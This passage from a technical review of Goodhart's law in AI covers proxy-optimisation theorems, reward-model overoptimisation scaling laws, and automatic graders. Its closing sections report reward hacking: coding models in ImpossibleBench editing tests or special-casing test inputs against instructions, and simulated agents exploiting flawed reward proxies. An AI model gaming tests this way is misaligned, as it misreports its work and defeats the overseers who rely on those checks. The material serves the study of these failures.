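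Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report the same rise and fall, and write that the example meets the conditions of their theorem, but it does so only while the attributes stay positive. Below zero, a sum of squares goes up again as an attribute gets worse, so negative well-being uses up resources that the optimiser could spend on the measured attributes. The goal therefore ends at 14.1 however low the bounds are. The compactness condition holds because the feasible states form a ball, but the cost is not strictly increasing. The theorem requires further neglect to keep freeing resources for the measured attributes. This is sometimes unrealistic, because a site that has removed its last unusual recommendation can't free any more space that way.

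In a published NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer similarly complained that the strict-increase assumptions "are doing a lot of work" and that the paper didn't discuss the intuition behind them.

Compactness rules out cases where a trade stays worthwhile however much is traded. Neth gives the example of a goal x + 2y, a budget x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the proxy and the goal reach their maximum together. But if the proxy is x, the loss grows without limit as the lower bound on y drops. So compactness is the condition for *every* incomplete proxy to fail this badly, but a particular proxy can fail without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough for compactness under some further conditions. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the gain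 in the goal per unit of resource spent on the attribute, and require this to fall towards zero as the attribute grows.

The theorem also covers only the limit of complete optimisation, so it can't be used to work out how much optimisation is safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell address this with a local result. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and weights them as the goal does, then any rise in the proxy near the current state also raises the goal. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the sensitivities start at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two. They become equal when all four attributes are at 5, which is where the total peaked.

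This local guarantee requires an optimiser that reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the proxy. A wasteful optimiser could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, and no neighbourhood would be safe. So the domain of validity depends on the optimiser as well as the proxy. Choosing the right attributes also takes knowledge of the goal, and another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that anyone who knew the true utility function could use it as the reward.

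### Worse than the best, or worse than the start

Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds in the 2ˣ + 2ʸ example with lower bounds of zero, yet maximising the proxy from a start of (2, 2) raises the goal from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out any goal with a floor. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the proxy leads to the same bad choice, but compactness no longer holds.

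He proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every feasible state where the goal is at its maximum, some omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted attribute is above its lower bound at the start, and every feasible state where it sits at that bound is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends in a state worse than doing nothing.

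In the same example, the best feasible state is x = y = 3.32, where the goal is 6.64. Maximising x gives a goal of 4.25, a loss of 2.40 relative to the best state. Neth calls this the *ideal proxy loss*, and it is also the most that anyone should give up to measure and maximise the goal directly. The *actual proxy loss* is the loss relative to the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

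If neither x nor y may be negative, both goals on the disc satisfy Minimal Balance, but only x + 3y satisfies Actual Balance from (0, 0.6). Its value there is 1.8, and no point with y = 0 has a value above 1.0.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already shown that the omitted attribute ends at its lower bound, and Actual Balance adds the assumption that all such states are worse than the starting state. The condition is useful in practice because people can often judge whether it holds. For example, a university department that rewards the number of papers can ask whether any number of insignificant papers would be better than what it publishes now. Neth argues that the answer will often be no, because the present state is usually at least somewhat balanced. But he admits that his results, too, concern the long run.

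### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can cover everything that matters and still be wrong in a few places. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how few errors make a proxy *catastrophic*, meaning that unlimited optimisation brings the expected goal value down to its minimum, whatever the method of optimisation. For a finite set of states with goal values between 0 and 1, one wrong state is enough to make a proxy catastrophic if no state has the perfect value of 1.

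One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. A proxy that values the first three correctly but gives the crash 1.0 is accurate for 75% of the settings, yet a strong enough optimiser will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a proxy could value more than 99.9999% of them correctly and still lead to a catastrophe (our arithmetic).

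More perfect states make the world safer. If people valued the best setting at 1, one error would only create a tie between that setting and the crash. A proxy would need a second error, lowering the value of the best setting, to be catastrophic. In general, a catastrophic proxy needs one more error than there are perfect states, provided the goal takes at least three different values.

These worst-case results show that a proxy with a given accuracy can be catastrophic, but not how often training would produce such a proxy. They also assume that the optimiser can reach every state.

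### Policies as points and rewards as directions

In reinforcement learning, the set of possible behaviours has an exact shape. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments with a finite number of states s and actions a. They describe a policy π by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps less:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

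Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1, and the sum runs over all steps t. The list of these numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. If R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, the policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a), written η · R. So each policy corresponds to a point, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which total reward increases at a constant rate.

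The points fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces, such as a polygon in two dimensions. Its corners are policies that never randomise. The faces are where options run out, because a policy reaches a face when it stops using some action altogether.

Karwowski and colleagues compare a proxy with the goal by projecting both reward vectors onto the space that the polytope spans, which removes differences that no policy can affect. They then measure the *projected angle* between the two resulting vectors. If this angle is zero, the proxy and the goal rank all policies the same way.

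An optimiser that starts inside the polytope and follows the steepest path moves straight along the proxy's direction. If the projected angle is below 90°, the goal rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and continues along it in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. This new direction can lower the goal.

A fall can happen only if the angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face, so a proxy close to the goal is less likely to cause one. With each turn, the proxy reward gained per unit of distance shrinks or stays the same. The path meets later faces more nearly head-on, so a fall becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

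In some environments, a small error in the reward can still lead to a bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an example in which the proxy gives a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the terminal goal. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward but then commits the agent to a long time in an ordinary state. The policy with the highest average proxy reward therefore stays in the intermediate state.

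### How often the goal falls

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common such falls are in many small simulated environments, including grid worlds, a grid with a cliff, random environments with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped ones. For each environment, they drew the goal and a second reward function at random and blended them in varying proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard and recorded the score on the goal. In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, that score ended below an earlier peak.

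Goodhart's law isn't universal, even when a misspecified proxy is optimized as hard as possible. In about four out of five cases, performance on the goal ended as high as it had ever been. That level could still be low, because performance under a poor proxy can level off far below the best achievable result without ever falling.

The 19.3% also depends heavily on how the proxies were made. Some were close to the goal and others nearly unrelated to it, and their errors were random. Learned reward models make systematic errors, such as overrating confident answers, which the grid doesn't include. The runs also started from random policies. If *Constructing Goodhart* is right that working systems have already made the improvements that require no trade-off, the grid may understate the risk for an already tuned system.

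In further tests on random environments, when the projected angle was larger, falls were larger (a correlation of 0.29) and the peak came earlier. The number of states made no significant difference.

### When to stop

The geometry also gives a rule for stopping before the goal starts to fall. Suppose the goal is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, and the optimiser's next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, the goal and the step lie on opposite sides of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ to each other. The step lowers the goal if this angle exceeds 90°, so it is safe for every possible goal as long as φ ≤ 90° − θ, or equivalently cos φ ≥ sin θ.

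The optimiser can calculate cos φ without knowing the goal, because it is the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance, divided by the length of the projected proxy vector. Writing J(π) for a policy's total proxy reward and ‖M‖ for that length, the rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

(J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)) / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ · ‖M‖

For θ = 30°, optimization stops when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate. For θ = 80°, it stops below 98% of the maximum, so almost any change of direction ends the run.

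If θ is a true upper bound, no step the optimiser takes lowers the goal value. Karwowski and colleagues also state that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case goal value, provided the rate of gain never increases along the path. If the rate does increase, the optimiser may stop too early, but the goal value still doesn't fall.

On the disc, the goal x + y is 45° away from the proxy x, and the rule stops on the edge once y is below 0.71. From (0, 0.9), it stops at the goal's peak. From (0, 0.6), it stops at (0.8, 0.6), just before the goal would fall. But the goal x − y is also 45° away from the proxy. If that were the real goal, stopping at (0.8, 0.6) would leave it at 0.2, while continuing to (1, 0) would raise it to 1.0. Because the rule has to avoid a fall in either goal, it often stops when continuing would have increased the real one.

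In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the early-stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff environment. The losses were very uneven, with a median of only about 0.1% in the random environments. Among the runs where true reward would have fallen, stopping early helped more when the fall was larger. We estimate from their linear regression, which explains only 23% of the variation, that stopping early gives a net benefit when the fall exceeds roughly a fifth of the full range of true reward.

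The rule also requires knowledge that developers may not have. Someone has to estimate θ, perhaps by checking a sample of behaviour against expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule at all. The optimiser also needs the occupancy measures, which it can estimate by running the policy many times, but this is slow and noisy. A language model's states are all the possible partial texts, so even a good estimate would miss nearly all of these states.

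Karwowski and colleagues suggest collecting better information about the goal after a stop, then continuing with an improved proxy. They prove that this reaches the best policy if the information keeps getting more accurate without limit. Neth discusses a looser rule of stopping when things are visibly getting worse. This rule doesn't require knowing the angle, but someone has to notice the decline in time, and he warns that the effects on the goal may be delayed or have other causes.

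## How far a learned reward model can be optimised

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule depends on the angle between proxy and goal, which nobody can calculate for a language model. To find out where a real reward model stops working, researchers have to optimise against it and track performance on the goal. Ideally, people would judge the outputs after each small step of optimisation. But estimating a single win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons (our arithmetic), and plotting a curve for each reward model takes many such estimates.

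### The gold-reward experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by using a model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on following instructions, and treated its score as the goal. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results throughout the process.

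The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human-written answers. Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. They optimised the policy against the proxies using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty.

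With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

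A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so this is only weak evidence that the reward model, not the policy, sets the limit.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one curve for each method:

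- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. The coefficients α and β are fitted and depend on the reward model. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective.

The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/(2β)

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. This is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

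d = exp(α/β − 1)

where the gold reward is β·exp(α/β − 1).

Past the peak, the best-of-n curve returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), or about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. On both curves, an over-optimised policy is therefore still better than the initial policy over a wide range of KL divergence.

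The reinforcement-learning peak is much more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-n peak. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the best-of-n peak from 1.6 to 2.8 nats and the reinforcement-learning peak from 20 to 106 nats. (These values are only illustrations, since the fitted coefficients differ between methods.) A small error in estimating β early in a training run could therefore put the predicted limit very far from the real one.

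Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but they chose it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse. In reinforcement learning, a larger proxy mainly lowered β and left α almost unchanged. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

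Gao and colleagues say α is lower than the slope of the proxy score because of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. They attribute β mostly to the extremal variant, because independent Gaussian noise would never make the gold reward fall. They expected no adversarial effects from models as weak as theirs and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

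In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-n did to reach the same gold reward, and also to pass the point where gold reward peaked. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Each reinforcement learning step changes the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

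KL counts every change to the output distribution, including changes that have nothing to do with reward. For example, a policy that drifts towards different synonyms may move several nats without affecting either score. Small, targeted changes can also have a large effect on reward while adding very little KL, as in Kwa and colleagues' construction with rare, extreme rewards.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy to achieve the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL is therefore a useful scale within one method and set-up, but a limit of 10 nats measured with best-of-n doesn't carry over to a reinforcement-learning run. Even within reinforcement learning, adding a KL penalty raised the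 proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons and never builds a separate reward model. It takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with β again the price of KL, and solves it for the reward:

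r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that trains the policy directly. One might hope that removing the proxy also removes overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of the gold reward, they measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the dataset's own. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. With loose constraints, models were often at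 their best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The curve d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well. The results suggest that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't identify which formula is correct.

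Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain two comparisons between the first and second answers, and each answer wins once. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy makes those two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each a probability of one half reaches that minimum, but so does one that gives both the same tiny probability and almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. Real preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability onto unrated ones without raising the loss. In a small simulated environment, all three methods did this.

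The rise and fall doesn't depend on measuring distance by KL divergence either. *RePO* (2025) describes a preference-training method with no reference model, and so no KL divergence to compute. The same logarithmic curve fit the GPT-4 win rates well when d was replaced by the average implicit reward margin during training.

### Repeated rounds of feedback

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's outputs, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If a policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, and the coefficients stay the same, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

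R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The rounds thus add β·d·log k to the gold reward. Under this formula, the peak moves k times further out and becomes k times as high (our derivation). These gains can't grow with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail once the rounds became short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions. After one round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative at divergences beyond about 200 nats, which best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ draws to reach. When each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward after four rounds remained positive even at high divergences. The gains shrank from round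 to round and levelled off after about three, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained with every variant they used.

Two choices made most of the difference:

- *Data*: training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest round's comparisons still prevented the collapse, so part of the benefit comes from seeing the current policy's outputs and not just from having more data. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies.
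- *Starting point*: restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The second result is a problem for the formula, which assumes that distances add up from round to round. They add up only when each round continues from the last, and that was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. When each round restarts instead, the distances don't accumulate, and the only benefit comes from a better reward model.

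### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps, but found no clear law for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. This part alone uses that paper's notation, where M is the number of comparisons (not the proxy) and K is the KL budget.

Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A larger p means more overlap between prompts, so a comparison made for one prompt helps more with others. The base policy chooses among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. For any policy that learns from the M comparisons and stays within the budget K, the average gain over the base policy is at most

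σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data.

For the KL budget, let R be the reward of the chosen response. Because the base policy ignores rewards, the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under it is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for any t > 0. A general inequality states that the average of any function f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the old one. With f = t(R − μ), this gives

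t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This bound grows in proportion to d, like the first term of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve.

The M comparisons in the data involve at most 2M different responses. The policy has no information about the others, which are worth μ on average. At best it can pick the highest-reward response among the about 2pM that appear in the data and suit the prompt. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where the policy does no better than μ. The argument doesn't assume that the labels are accurate, so the bound also holds for noisy ones.

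With p = 1, the bound works out as follows (our arithmetic):

| Comparisons | KL budget beyond which the data set the limit (nats) | Highest possible gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of comparisons supports only 2.3 more nats of optimisation, and a hundredfold increase raises the limit on optimisation by less than a quarter. If p is 0.01, the amount of data required in every row is a hundred times larger.

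A policy can come close to the upper bound. Aouad and colleagues pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which ranks them all. Choosing the best-ranked of a random subset gives a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both K and p√(2M) are large. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, this gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. The useful KL budget is known only to within a factor of about two. For 3,000 comparisons and p = 1, this construction stops benefiting from extra KL at about 4.3 nats, while the upper bound allows improvement up to 8.7.

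The theorem explains why gold reward can stop rising as optimisation increases, but not why it can fall. Its proxy scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so it is an unbiased estimate, and the average gold reward of any policy equals its average proxy score. Optimising this proxy harder may therefore fail to raise the average gold reward, but it can't lower it. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with log(pM) and warn that a faster increase risks overoptimisation, but any actual loss has to come from errors that a trained network makes and their proxy doesn't.

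### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. They took 1,000 user prompts from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena and sampled 600 answers to each from a Qwen3 policy, making 300 pairs per prompt. For each setting, they compared ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They applied each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights the sampled answers by exponential tilting. They recorded the highest average gold reward across all optimisation strengths and fitted it with a + b·f(M) for four functions f.

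The table gives the share of variance (R²) that each function explained in four of their ten settings.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

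These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The case for √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because √(log M) is nearly a straight line in log M over this range. A statistical test favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with exact labels, but it couldn't separate the two functions for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, even with exact labels. For that proxy with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the exact ones, log M fitted slightly better with both methods. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% leaves out the noisy settings, where R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

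The experiment tests the shape of the law but not its level, because a and b are free parameters. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8.0 nats, which caps the theoretical gain at 4.0 standard deviations. If p = 1, the amount of data would set a lower cap only with fewer than about 1,500 comparisons (our arithmetic). A smaller p would raise that threshold, but nobody has measured p.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest proxy was trained on two prompts and the largest on 1,000. Some of the improvement probably comes from training on more kinds of prompt. A team that collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

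The theory also assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare before learning anything about the rewards. Repeated feedback breaks this assumption, because each round's pairs come from a policy that earlier comparisons have already improved. Aouad and colleagues leave repeated feedback to future work. Their Gaussian assumption also held only approximately, since the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side in each of four prompts they examined.

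### When the gold reward is itself a proxy

All these experiments measure the goal with another model, called the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But the larger model can still be wrong about what people want.

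An example in Gao and colleagues' appendix shows the gold model scoring a wrong answer above a correct one. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, best-of-n returns "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it returns an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it returns an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence, but here the gold score recovers when a person's rating would not. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and human intent as the main limitation of their work, and they warn that reward models may share errors.

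Errors shared with the gold model would make a proxy look more reliable than it is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter gold model from the Qwen3 family to train proxies from the same family. It acknowledges that on outputs far from the training data, the gold model and the proxies may both revert to the preferences of their original models, so part of the measured advantage could come from this family resemblance. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by using a gold model from a different family than the proxies, though their proxies and policy share a family.

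The choice of simulated judge can determine whether overoptimisation appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares reward models trained on human preferences with others trained on simulated ones. With human preferences, the win rate rose and then fell as models scored higher on the proxy. With plain GPT-4 preferences, the win rate did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The fall reappeared when the simulation varied its annotators and added noise to their choices. Noise isn't always necessary, since Gao and colleagues saw a fall with noiseless labels. A simulated judge whose preferences match people's on ordinary answers may still give a wrong estimate of how far a reward model can be optimised.

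Few tests use human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses GPT-4o instead, for the usual stated reasons that human evaluation is expensive and can't provide timely scores during training.

The clearest test with human judges predates the gold-reward method. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies with a range of KL penalties against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, which had learned from about 47,000 human comparisons (our sum of the paper's counts). Labellers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with the dataset's reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Of the policies whose samples the paper prints, the most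 heavily optimised had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting policy. The final policies, trained against later reward models, stayed at 14 and 18 nats.

The same project compared reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. When best-of-n was used to optimise ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when it was used to optimise the reward models. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still matched labellers' preferences 62% of the time.

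So the rise and fall also occurs when people are the judges. It is much less certain that the formulas put the peak in the right place for people, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to be tested. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) examines only the very start of the curve. It uses human ratings of 1,600 summaries, with an open reward model and an open language-model judge as proxies. For each aspect of quality, it predicts from 480 summaries how much human ratings of the other 1,120 would improve under mild selection for a high proxy score. Adding a second-order term to the prediction reduced the error by 27% for the reward model and 24.5% for the judge. The human gain was therefore measurably curved even under mild selection, but the test stops far short of the pressure at which ratings might begin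 to fall.

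## Automatic graders and models able to exploit them

Besides reward models, developers use graders that apply fixed rules or rely on a second language model. A *test suite* runs a program on a fixed list of inputs and passes it if every result matches the expected one. A *model judge* is a language model that reads an output and scores it, usually against written criteria. Developers use all of these graders to train models as well as to compare them. Training with rewards from tests and answer keys is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

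A model judge can assess more than a test suite or an answer key can, but Wang and colleagues point out that any model trained on its judgments inherits its blind spots and stylistic preferences. When the graded model can edit files or run commands, as coding agents can, it may also be able to change the tests or logs that determine its score.

### The same tests with a different author

Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of the incorrect programs that ordinary programmers write. If 60% of their programs are correct, 62% pass, and 97% of the passing programs are correct. Now suppose a model also solves 60% of the tasks properly, but has learned in training to get a wrong program past the tests in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. Then 96% of its programs pass, and only 63% of those are correct. (We made up these numbers for illustration.)

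The tests are identical in both cases, but the 5% depended on the kinds of mistake programmers make as well as on the tests. People trying to solve the task rarely write a wrong program that happens to pass every test. Anyone who validated the suite on human code would have measured 97% and seen no sign of a problem.

This is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, with the graded model in the place of Hennessy and Goodhart's applicants. The model doesn't need a hostile motive, because training that rewards passing reinforces whatever passes. The proxy's errors depend on how good the model is at finding them. A description of a grader's domain of validity therefore has to specify which models it covers, and that domain can shrink when a more capable model comes out, even if the grader hasn't changed.

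### Abrupt falls in more capable agents

In an early experiment, described in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability while holding the proxy fixed. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments. They trained agents on each, varying the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and scored them on the true reward.

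| Environment | How the proxy differed from the goal | True reward as agents grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt fall |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No fall |
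| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No fall |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Medical risk instead of cost to the patient | Fall, not abrupt |

In one traffic environment, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The goal is a short average commute and the proxy is a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. The cars on the highway then kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the wait on the ramp made the average commute much longer. There was no sign of this in the smaller agents' results, and Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating a trend isn't enough to catch such failures.

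They also checked whether the proxies were simply bad. For each environment, they ran 30 episodes with a policy from early in training and 30 with the policy that reached the highest proxy reward. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even for the trained policy. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation. A policy can exploit a proxy despite a positive correlation because the correlation compares episodes of a single policy, in which luck makes some episodes better than others by both measures. It doesn't show how that policy compares with a different one that never merges.

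Four of the nine proxies did no harm as agents grew, so a flawed reward doesn't always fail at higher capability. But that result covers only the range Pan and colleagues tested. In the Atari game, a proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as models got larger, yet longer training on such a proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

These agents were small networks that learned by trial and error, without any description of how they were scored. Their behavior is closer to the extremal variant than to the adversarial one. A language model with access to a test file, however, can read what the grader checks.

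### Tests that contradict the task

On an ordinary coding benchmark, a pass can come from a real solution or from a trick, and somebody has to read the code to tell which. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the written task. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in large projects, and 103 harder, self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. A language model then altered the tests in two ways:

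- *One-off*: one expected value is changed to a wrong one.
- *Conflicting*: a test is duplicated with a different expected value, so the suite contradicts itself.

Zhong and colleagues instructed models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong. An honest model should therefore score zero, so the pass rate measures cheating. For the SWE-bench tasks, they checked whether the original correct fix failed the altered tests and discarded the tasks where it passed.

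GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models mainly edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised particular test cases or interfered with how the tests compared results. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

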